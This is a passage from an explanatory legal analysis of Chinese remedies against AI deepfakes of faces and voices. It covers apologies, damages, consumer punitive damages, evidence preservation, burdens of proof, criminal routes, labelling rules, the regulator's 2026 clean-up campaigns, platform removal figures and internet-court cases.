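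A useful model is a 2018 judicial interpretation on preliminary orders in intellectual property cases, under which judges compare the harm to each side, consider the public interest, and normally question both sides before deciding. A court following it in the restaurant case would probably contact the cook, ask for the original file from the phone, and leave the video online for the day or two this takes. If real doubt remained, the court could order the platform to mark the video as disputed, which would limit the damage to the manager while still letting customers see the warning.

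## Compensation, apology and proof

An urgent court order can take the pharmacist's video offline, but she normally has to sue and win to get an apology or compensation for the customers she has lost. Much of the evidence she needs may be in the records of the companies she is suing.

### Stopping the violation and deleting the copy

Article 995 of the Civil Code, which WIPO quotes in its summary of the Yin case, exempts demands for an end to a violation, the restoration of a reputation or an apology from the limitation period. If the video is still online in ten years, the pharmacist can still have it removed. Her claim for compensation has the ordinary three-year limit, which starts when she knows, or should know, of the harm and who caused it.

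Removing the published fake may not be enough. The television chef whose clone sold frying pans could get the advertisement taken down while the freelancer and the app maker kept her clips, a map of her face and a model of her voice, which they could use to make another advertisement in minutes. She should therefore also ask the court to order them to delete this material. In Yin's case the companies had withdrawn their products before the judgment, but withdrawal does not delete the voice model behind a product.

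### Apologies

Under Article 1000 of the Code, an apology must be proportionate to what the defendant did and how far its effects spread. Sun posted sexualised drawings of Cheng in a WeChat group, so an apology in that group would fit the harm better than a notice in a national newspaper.

If the defendant refuses to apologise, the court can publish an announcement or the judgment in a newspaper or online and charge the defendant for it. This gives the victim a public record that the fake was unlawful.

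A public apology can also make things worse. If the maker of the pharmacist's video apologises to the whole city, thousands of people who never saw it will learn that it exists. The pharmacist could ask for a written apology addressed to her, or for a public one that calls the video fake without describing it. The face-swap app's operator had to apologise to Liao in writing, according to China IP Law Update.

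### Financial loss

Under Article 1182 of the Code, courts measure financial loss by either what the claimant lost or what the defendant gained. Under the older Tort Liability Law, a court could use the defendant's gain only if the claimant's loss was hard to establish. The Code drops that condition, which helps people when a stranger earns more from their faces than they would have earned themselves.

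Suppose the chef normally charges 80,000 yuan for an endorsement, and the seller made a profit of 60 yuan on each pan. She can claim her lost fee or the seller's gain, but not both. If the seller sold 1,000 pans, it gained 60,000 yuan, so she should claim her fee. If it sold 5,000, it gained 300,000 yuan and she would do better to claim that, although the seller will argue that many buyers wanted a cheap pan and did not care who recommended it.

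Often nobody can prove either figure, so the court sets an amount according to the circumstances. For violations committed online, a Supreme People's Court judicial interpretation, last amended in 2020, caps this amount at 500,000 yuan.

### Serious mental distress

Article 1183 allows damages for mental distress only to natural persons whose distress is serious. Judges consider how blameworthy the defendant was, the purpose and manner of the act, its consequences, any profit, the defendant's ability to pay and local living standards. A sexual fake that a colleague sends to the victim's whole office is much more likely to meet the seriousness standard than a cloned voice that reads out bus timetables.

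Yin and Cheng both sought compensation for economic and emotional harm. The court awarded Yin compensation for economic loss, while Cheng received damages for emotional distress. These results fit the harm in each case, since Yin's voice had a market price and Cheng's main injury was humiliation.

Under Article 996, a person who licensed their face can sue for breach of contract and also claim damages for serious mental distress if the breach harmed a personality right. An actor whose licensed digital double appears in a pornographic film could use this rule.

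### What courts have awarded

Published sums are scarce. The Beijing Internet Court's case summaries list what the defendants had to pay for, but not how much.

| Claimant | Facts | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Yin | Two companies turned a voice-over artist's recordings into a text-to-speech product | 250,000 yuan |
| Wang Lin (pseudonym) | A recruitment campaign played messages in a copy of a voice actor's voice | 50,000 yuan |
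| Voice actor in Chengdu | An app offered a similar voice, which the court did not find distinctive enough | Nothing |
| Li | A bookseller profited from videos with an education expert's face and cloned voice | Economic loss and legal expenses; no published sum |
| Liao | An app made face-swapping templates from a blogger's videos | Emotional distress; no published sum |
| Cheng | A member of a chat group made sexualised AI drawings from a profile photograph | Emotional distress; no published sum |
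| He | An app let users create AI companions modelled on a public figure | Economic loss and emotional distress; no published sum |
| Operator of *Genshin Impact* | A company sold voice packs that copied 63 game characters | 750,000 yuan |

A company won the last award under competition and copyright law, so that award is not a fair guide to what a person can expect. Of the two voice actors who won, Yin received about 42 percent of the 600,000 yuan she claimed, and Wang received a sixth of the 300,000 yuan she claimed.

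Commercial use explains much of the difference between Yin's and Wang's cases. Companies sold the clone of Yin's voice as a product, while the clone of Wang's voice only read out a brief prompt. Wang's voice also had a lower market value because few people knew her.

Measuring loss by market value works badly for people who do not sell their voice or face. A schoolteacher has no usual licence fee, and a student who fakes the teacher's voice or face for fun makes no profit. Unless the teacher loses work, almost all compensation has to come from damages for distress, and Article 1183 sets no scale for these.

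#### Whether an award covers the cost of suing

Court fees are low. Under the national fee rules, a personality-rights case costs 100 to 500 yuan, plus a small percentage of any damages claimed above 50,000 yuan. A claim for 300,000 yuan, like Wang's, would cost between 1,600 and 2,000 yuan, and the losing side normally pays the fee.

Lawyers, notaries and experts cost far more. The 2020 interpretation lets courts treat reasonable spending on investigation and evidence as part of the claimant's loss. Courts may also add lawyers' fees, depending on the case, but a winning claimant cannot count on recovering them in full.

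Suppose the pharmacist spends 2,000 yuan on a notary and 15,000 on a lawyer. The court awards her 10,000 yuan for distress, all of the notary's fee and 8,000 yuan towards the lawyer's fee. She receives 20,000 yuan after spending 17,000, which leaves her 3,000 for months of effort. If the court had awarded nothing for the lawyer's fee, she would have lost 5,000. Money is therefore a weak reason for many private victims to sue, and the apology or the deletion order may matter more.

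### Buyers deceived by a fake endorsement

The people who bought frying pans because they trusted the chef also have a claim. According to Legal Daily, courts will support punitive damages for consumers when a seller's use of AI to impersonate a celebrity and sell goods amounts to fraud. Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court told China Youth Daily that the law could not require every consumer to see through such fakes.

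*China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) describes the rule as covering livestream sales. But the Chinese term, 带货, means promoting goods to an online audience, so the rule should also cover recorded advertisements.

The amount comes from Article 55 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law. A seller who commits fraud must pay three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan, on top of the buyer's ordinary loss. For a pan that cost 200 yuan:

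- the punitive damages are 3 × 200 = 600 yuan
- a buyer who returns the pan also gets back the 200 yuan, so the total is 800 yuan

The 500-yuan minimum helps people who bought something cheap. Three times the price of a 40-yuan spatula is only 120 yuan, so that buyer would get 500 yuan instead.

The pan does not have to be defective, because the seller lied about who recommended it. But the seller must have deceived buyers deliberately, so a seller who honestly relied on a forged licence would not have defrauded anyone.

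None of this money goes to the chef. She cannot claim triple damages herself either, because Chinese courts can award punitive damages only where a statute provides for them, and the Code does not provide for them in portrait or voice claims. Buyers' claims can also reduce hers. If hundreds of buyers win refunds, the seller's profit shrinks, and so does any claim the chef bases on that profit. It would then be safer for her to base her claim on the fee she lost.

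The buyers' claims could frighten the seller more than hers. Punitive damages of 600 yuan a pan are ten times the profit on each sale, though few buyers will go to court over a frying pan.

### Preserving an online fake

A fake can disappear within minutes of a complaint, and the person who posted it may then deny it ever existed. A victim's screen recording is evidence, but the other side can accuse the victim of editing it. A notary can open the link on a separate device and record what appears. Courts must accept notarised electronic data as authentic unless the other side has enough evidence to disprove it.

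Blockchain storage is a common alternative. The service calculates a file's digital fingerprint and stores it in a shared record that is very hard to change. If someone later alters the file, its fingerprint will no longer match the stored one.

Articles 17 and 18 of the Opinions cover fact-finding and the review of evidence. Sun Haoliang writes that under these rules, judges should focus on whether the data was authentic before it went onto the blockchain and whether the platform that stored it is reliable. The fingerprint can prove that nobody has changed a screenshot since it was stored, but not that it was genuine before then. The pharmacist should therefore use a service that captures the live page directly, so that nobody can claim she altered the screenshot before uploading it.

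She should also download the video itself. Since September 2025, AI services have had to put a hidden label with the provider's name or code in the files they generate. Screen recordings and some platforms' copies lose that label.

### Showing who made it

The account owner whom the platform identifies may not have made the fake. The owner of "Night Rain 88" could say that a friend sent the video. That would not excuse posting it, but the pharmacist would need more evidence to win a claim that the owner made it. Logs from the AI service could show which account uploaded her holiday photograph.

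Chinese law generally requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, after which they may delete them. A victim who expects to need the logs can ask a court to preserve them as evidence, even before suing. Sun adds that a court can collect evidence itself if objective reasons prevent a party from getting it.

Article 17 also helps people who don't know what they need to prove. According to People's Court Daily, the adjudication committee changed the draft to require judges to give guidance on this. If the judge sees that the pharmacist has proved the video is fake but has no evidence connecting it to the defendant, the judge should tell her while she can still look for some.

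#### AI output as evidence

A model's output is sometimes the claimant's best evidence. Suppose the app maker says its model cannot produce the chef's face unless a user uploads her picture. If her lawyer types only "friendly middle-aged chef" and her face appears, that output is evidence against the app maker's claim.

Sun explains that judges should examine how the prompt was written, how it affected the result and whether repeated tests give consistent results. If the claimant's face appears in 18 of 20 attempts, the test is strong evidence against the app maker. One match in 200 could be chance. If the prompt describes her hairstyle, glasses and chin dimple, a match would prove little about what the model produces without those details.

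Courts should be similarly cautious about AI detectors. In a Beijing case, a platform hid a 200-word post by a user named Tang and banned Tang for a day because its software had classified the post as unlabelled AI-generated text. Tang had written it directly on the platform and so had no drafts to show. The court held that the platform controlled the software and had to explain its result. The platform provided the algorithm's official filing information but could not explain how the algorithm had reached this decision, and it lost. A defendant who claims that a genuine video is a deepfake should not succeed on an unexplained detector score either.

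### When a company withholds its records

The rule on withheld evidence is the most useful one for a victim facing an AI company. If a party refuses without good reason to produce documents or electronic data it holds, and the other side claims that this evidence is unfavourable to that party, the court may accept the claim, according to Beijing News. The Court's general rules of civil evidence already allowed this, so the Opinions mainly encourage judges to do it in AI cases.

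The chef's request would have to be specific. She could ask for the March generation logs of the freelancer's account, explain that the app's watermark appears on both advertisements, and state that the logs will show that the app maker let the account copy her face after she gave notice. If the app maker refuses to produce the logs, the court can treat her claim about them as true. It should not also assume that the company earned two million yuan from her face, because generation logs would not show earnings.

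The court does not have to draw the inference, and a company may have a good reason for having no records. Routine deletion after the required period and before anyone had complained is a good reason, but deleting the same logs a week after receiving the complainant's notice is not. Trade secrecy should rarely excuse a company from producing records either, because the court can examine confidential evidence outside a public hearing. Zhao tells companies that how they maintain technical records matters well before a dispute reaches court.

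### Whether developers must account for training data

In copyright disputes, the Opinions go further and require a developer who denies infringement to prove where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. A copyright owner who sues an AI developer or provider must first produce initial evidence that the model generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to the owner's work. Li Jian of the Supreme People's Court explained the rule to China Youth Daily by saying that the technology is complex and opaque and that outsiders cannot obtain the evidence.

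The Opinions do not state this duty for faces or voices. This matters less for faces, because Article 4 does not require a claimant to prove what went into the model. The voice clause applies only if the defendant used the person's voice as training material. A voice actor therefore has to prove something that only the developer knows, without the rule that helps a copyright owner in the same position.

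A developer can argue that the drafters deliberately left the disclosure duty out of the clause on voices, since they wrote that clause in detail and put the duty elsewhere. Similarity is also weaker evidence of copying for voices than for books, because two strangers can sound alike but two novelists do not write the same page by accident. A developer should not have to disclose its training records to everyone who hears a resemblance.

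These reasons justify demanding more from the claimant at the start, but not refusing disclosure altogether. Li Jian's explanation applies just as well to voices. The Shanghai courts had already used a copyright test to make the company in Wang's case explain where its voice came from. In Tang's case, a contract dispute, the duty to explain also fell on the party that controlled the technology.

Courts could help voice actors by putting the burden of proof on the developer, who would then lose if it produced all its records and they still did not show whether it had used the actor's voice. Courts could instead rely on the rule about withheld evidence, under which a developer who had produced everything would not lose merely because the answer remained unclear.

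The rule about withheld evidence is the safer basis, because the Opinions cannot create a burden of proof that the statutes do not support. But the result in Wang's case was closer to a shift in the burden, because the company lost after saying it could not tell what had gone into the model. Other courts will probably follow that approach where an expert comparison finds a strong match, though none has to.

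An actor can also add a claim over the voiceprint under the Personal Information Protection Law, which makes the company prove that it was not at fault. The actor would still have to show that the company processed the data.

### When to go to the police

Some fakes are crimes as well as civil wrongs. How much the police will do depends on the offence.

**Fraud.** The police investigate fraud themselves. For online fraud, the threshold for prosecution is 3,000 yuan. Someone who sends 20,000 yuan to a scammer after a fake video call from a relative should report it immediately, while there may still be money to freeze. The relative can also report the copied face, but any recovered money belongs to the person who paid. The pan seller's case is less clear. The police could treat it as fraud if the seller took payment and never sent any pans. If buyers received decent pans at a normal price,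 the dispute is more likely to remain a matter for consumer law and the advertising regulator.

Article 246 of the Criminal Law covers both defamation and insult. Only defamation requires invented facts, such as the caption claiming that the pharmacist sleeps with customers, so an uncaptioned sexual fake posted to humiliate her can still count as insult. The pharmacist's video had enough views by Tuesday to count as serious defamation, but she would normally have to bring the prosecution herself.

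The pharmacist may not have the evidence about the defendant that she needs for a private prosecution. Since 2015, Article 246 has let a court ask the police to help when the victim of online insult or defamation has real difficulty providing evidence. The pharmacist can also report the video as a public-security offence.

**Threats.** If someone demands money to keep a fake private, the victim should report the demand as extortion and does not have to wait until the fake is published.

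A conviction makes a later civil case easier to prove, because the victim can normally rely on the basic facts the criminal court established. But it can reduce her compensation, because under a 2021 judicial interpretation on criminal procedure, courts generally do not accept claims for mental distress from victims of crime, even in a separate civil lawsuit. This rule fits poorly with Article 187 of the Code, under which punishment does not cancel civil liability. It matters most to victims of sexual fakes, who may have little financial loss to claim. The pharmacist should ask a lawyer about it before she starts a private prosecution.

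## What regulators, platforms and courts do in practice

Police and judges deal with individual fakes, while the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, mostly works through companies. It sets duties for AI services and platforms, then runs campaigns in which the platforms delete millions of pieces of content.

### Labels and filings

The labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 require an AI service to attach two labels, as Han Kun explains. One is visible or audible, such as a line of text or a spoken notice. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the provider and the item.

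When someone uploads a video, the platform must check its metadata for the hidden label. If the label is there, the platform must tell viewers that AI generated the video. If there is no label but the user declares that the video came from AI, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the video as suspected of being AI-generated. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

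A user can ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label, provided that the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record for at least six months. This exception allows a dishonest user to post the copy without disclosing that AI made it. The hidden label should still identify it as AI-generated, unless the user has removed the label or re-recorded the video from a screen.

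App stores have to ask developers whether an app generates content with AI, and check its labels. Huawei added such a review to its store in 2026, according to *人工智能月刊*, a July newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所).

Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, face-swapping and voice-cloning services must prompt users to obtain consent and must prominently mark output that could confuse the public. If a service can influence public opinion, its provider must also file the algorithm with the regulator and assess the safety of new features before launching them. An app with a valid filing number can still produce an unlawful fake, because filing does not authorise it to copy anyone's face or voice.

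Since 15 July 2026, rules have required services that simulate a personality for continuing emotional interaction to remind users that they are dealing with AI. These rules could apply to companions like those in He's case if a court or regulator treated the bookkeeping app's flirtatious messages as emotional interaction. The April 2026 draft rules on digital humans would require the words "digital human" to stay on screen the whole time.

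### Why a label does not replace consent

Suppose a dental clinic generates a video of a well-known actor recommending its implants, without the actor's consent. The words "AI-generated" appear in every frame and the hidden label is intact, so the clinic has followed the labelling rules. The actor can still sue, because Article 4, as People's Court Daily summarises it, has no exception for labelled content.

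Suppose instead that the actor agreed, but the clinic removed the labels because they looked ugly. The portrait rules protect the actor's control over their face, so an actor who agreed has no claim under them. The regulator can still have the video taken down and the clinic's account penalized, because the labelling rules protect viewers from being misled about how the video was made.

A label may still help the clinic, because patients who saw it would find it harder to claim that the clinic had tricked them into believing the actor's endorsement was real.

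### The 2026 clean-up campaigns

The regulator took two smaller actions early in the year. In February it penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a drive against unlabelled AI content, TechNode (2026) reported. The violations included impersonating public figures and inventing stories and incidents. Asia Business Daily's *98,000 Zimeiti Accounts Sanctioned En Masse* reports that the regulator deleted more than 708,000 pieces of AI-generated false content and other harmful material over the Lunar New Year holiday. The two counts may overlap.

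OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes the authorities as removing the accounts for posting AI content without labels. The accounts belonged to independent publishers, known in Chinese as *zimeiti* ("self-media"). "Sanctioned" is safer than "removed" because it also covers milder penalties, such as a temporary ban on posting.

The main campaign began on 30 April and was to last four months, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Merits & Tree relays the results of the campaign's first phase, and the Cyberspace Administration of China published the second-phase results on 2 September. Jiang (2025), in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, reported on the first phase of a similar campaign a year earlier.

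| | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | 20 June 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Items removed | Over 960,000 | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts sanctioned | Over 3,700 | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| AI products, apps and websites | Over 3,500 violations | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| Main targets | Misuse of AI such as deepfakes | Unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned training data, missing labels | False information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation, harm to children, fake engagement |

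The second-phase count of removed items is smaller than the first-phase count, so it cannot include the first phase. The 2026 campaign therefore removed more than 11.6 million items across the two phases, if the regulator counted none of them twice.

Most of these may not have involved anyone's face or voice, but the regulator published no separate total for impersonation. It grouped its second-phase examples under seven headings, only one of which was impersonation. Under that heading, it named accounts on Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu and WeChat that had used face and voice swaps to show public figures kissing or dancing suggestively, and had made money from the attention. Other headings covered AI videos that distorted classic novels, fake disaster scenes, and violent cartoons aimed at children.

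The first phase of the 2026 campaign removed about six times as many items and sanctioned seven times as many accounts as the first phase in 2025. The labelling rules were not yet in force in the spring of 2025, so the regulator had a new kind of violation to look for in 2026, and deepfakes may not have grown at the same rate.

Platforms usually remove the offender's post or account. App companies that refuse to correct violations risk a warning, a fine, removal from app stores or closure. In a 2025 case, regulators in Quanzhou fined a company 150,000 yuan and confiscated its illegal gains over AI impersonations of Yu Donglai, a well-known supermarket owner, according to the OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025). Such fines go to the state, so Yu would have had to sue to get compensation.

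### What platforms remove

Platforms also publish their own totals, which give more detail on faces and voices. In November 2025, Douyin said it had acted against 11,000 creator accounts for impersonation and taken down more than 6,700 products since starting a campaign against fake celebrity endorsements (China Daily, 2025). It had also removed more than 10,000 marketing videos that faked the face and voice of one actress, Wen. Its other measures included cutting off livestreams and freezing the sellers' proceeds. Freezing proceeds is a stronger measure than deleting a video, because a seller who has already been paid loses little from the deletion.

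Douyin later announced that it had removed more than 538,000 videos in 2026 for AI face-swapping, unauthorised use of likenesses and similar violations, according to StreamingMeme's *Douyin removes 538k videos amid wider China AI content crackdown*, a summary of a Global Times report. The summary is undated, so it is unclear how many months the figure covers. It also describes the measures as targeting intellectual property infringement, so some of the videos may have copied characters or films instead of people.

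China Daily published two conflicting accounts of figures from Hongguo, a short-drama platform under Douyin's owner ByteDance. In April, China Daily's *AI misusers must face harsher music* (2026) reported that Hongguo had dealt with 670 dramas for misusing AI-generated material, and had already taken down 1,718 comic-style dramas in the first quarter for breaking its rules. A month later, China Daily (2026) described the 670 as part of the 1,718 and said Hongguo suspected them of using people's faces without consent. The first version is closer to the platform's announcement. Adding the two numbers could count some dramas twice, and the 670 can't be treated as a count of proven violations.

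Cost helps explain why producers use people's faces without consent. Sixth Tone reports that an AI short drama typically costs a few thousand yuan and takes less than five days to make, while a top human actor often charges 15,000 to 30,000 yuan for a single day. Companies often collect actors' pictures from the internet as references. Draft rules would require them to get the actor's consent first, or a parent's if the actor is a minor. Yicai, a business news outlet, described in September how an ordinary person's selfie on social media can also become reference material for a character in an AI drama.

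According to the regulator, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and other platforms have expanded their libraries of faces and voiceprints to find fakes without waiting for complaints. Platforms can only use these libraries to recognise people who are in them. The libraries probably help celebrities most, since a platform has little reason to store an ordinary person's face or voice until someone fakes it.

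Voice cloning seems harder to police than face-swapping. A week after the Supreme People's Court released the Opinions, CCTV reported that face-swapping offers had become hard to find online but that sellers were still advertising voice cloning. A Court official had told Yicai that copying a voice convincingly costs only a few yuan. The Opinions probably don't explain why face-swapping offers became scarce, because they give regulators no new powers and the four-month campaign had just finished.

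### Cases in the internet courts

Neither the Beijing nor the Guangzhou Internet Court appears to publish a count of cases about copied faces and voices. *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing* (Cao, 2025) reports that the Beijing court concluded more than 245,000 cases of all kinds between September 2018 and September 2025. Zhao Changxin, a vice-president of the court, said that AI cases, mainly about copyright and whether AI products infringe people's rights, were "growing rapidly", but gave no number. Judge Zhao Qi has since told China Daily that disputes over faces and voices are becoming more frequent.

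An official of the Guangzhou court said in July 2026 that it had accepted about 700 AI cases in roughly three years, National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) reported. The figure covers AI cases of every kind, including disputes over pictures and text, but some English-language accounts misreported it as 700 cases of stolen faces.

吴 (2026), in *云端司法护航8年*, reports that the same court concluded 712 copyright cases about AI-generated content in 2025. That is more than the official's three-year total of 700, so either the court defined the two figures differently or one of them is wrong. In 2025 the court also accepted nearly 600 lawsuits over AI-generated pictures that were filed in bulk. Companies that enforce copyright for profit filed 70 percent of them. If the three-year total includes these lawsuits, only about 100 cases remain for everything else, including faces and voices.

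The figures will become even harder to compare over time. On 1 November 2025 the Supreme People's Court changed the internet courts' jurisdiction, adding disputes over personal information and privacy and removing online copyright disputes. The Guangzhou court's AI caseload could therefore fall sharply in 2026 while the number of people suing over deepfakes rises.

In a Guangzhou case, a man surnamed Cao gave an AI tool about 1,700 characters of false claims that an investment company's executive had committed crimes, and told it to expand them into a 10,000-character article. He published the result as his own original work, and it had more than 11,000 views before it was taken down. The court held that Cao could not blame the technology because he had steered the content and decided to publish it. It ordered him to apologise publicly and compensate the company for its financial loss.

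In the other case, an institution sued after an AI service told a user that it was not a "proper" one. According to National Business Daily, the court found that the user's yes-or-no question and the vague word "proper" had influenced the answer, and held that the provider could not bear all the responsibility. The court also considered whether the provider's sources were credible and whether its technology met the usual standard. Under Article 7 of the Opinions, a judge would now also ask whether the institution had notified the provider.

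#### Why removals and lawsuits cannot be compared

One lawsuit can cover many removals, so comparing millions of removals with a few hundred lawsuits does not show that hardly anyone goes to court. If Wen had sued one company over all 10,000 fake videos, Douyin would have counted 10,000 removals and the court one case.

A removal also does not mean that anyone's rights were violated, because platforms delete unlabelled videos of people who agreed to appear in them and AI cartoons with no real people in them. The regulator's totals come largely from content that platforms deleted on its instructions, so a single fake on Douyin could appear in both the regulator's figures and the platform's. Courts sometimes count the cases they accept and sometimes the ones they conclude.

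Many lawsuits also end without a ruling on whether a fake was unlawful. 刘 (2026), in *北京互联网法院8年审结涉老网络侵权纠纷4667件*, reports that the Beijing Internet Court accepted 4,671 online infringement cases involving people aged 60 or over in its first eight years and concluded 4,667 of them. In 68 percent, the parties settled through mediation or the claimant withdrew. Only some of these cases involved AI, but deepfake disputes may well end similarly.

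### The Opinions in their first three months

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have published a judgment that cites the Opinions. The closest is the Shanghai appeal ruling of 29 September for the voice actor Wang, which uses wording similar to that of Article 4.

A court official in Hangzhou mentioned the Opinions when explaining a typical case to China National Radio in November. Two people, Zhang and Wang, had obtained strangers' photographs, phone numbers and identity details from a foreign social media app. They used AI to turn the photographs into videos of the strangers nodding and blinking, as shopping platforms require when users log in with their faces. An app on their phone then sent the videos to the platform in place of the camera feed. Once logged in to the accounts, they collected delivery addresses and shopping-cart contents and sold them.

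The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that the defendants had infringed the personal information rights of many people and harmed the public interest. Ye Yongqing, a judge's assistant, listed the Opinions, the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law among the rules that now cover such conduct. China National Radio did not report that the judgment relied on the Opinions. The facts would fit Article 4 well, though, because logging in with a fake face is plainly a use of that face.

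The Beijing Internet Court released ten typical cases about older people in October, and 刘 does not mention the Opinions when describing them. One case, which the court decided before the Opinions existed, concerns Li, the education expert whose cloned voice was used to sell books. The compensation was 120,000 yuan, including Li's reasonable expenses, an amount the court's earlier summary left out.

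Another of the ten cases is relevant to Article 4's protection of the dead, although it seems to have involved an ordinary photograph. A biotechnology company used a portrait of Yao, who had died aged over 100, to promote its products online. Yao's five surviving children sued, and the court ordered the company to apologise and to compensate them for distress and financial loss. The court reportedly ruled against the company because it had used the portrait without consent, and there was no suggestion that it had mocked Yao. The ruling supports the broader reading of Article 4, under which relatives do not have to show that a digital likeness is degrading.

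The lack of citations after three months is unsurprising, since most cases decided this autumn began well before September. Platforms could have moved faster, but none appears to have announced a rule change that refers to the Opinions.
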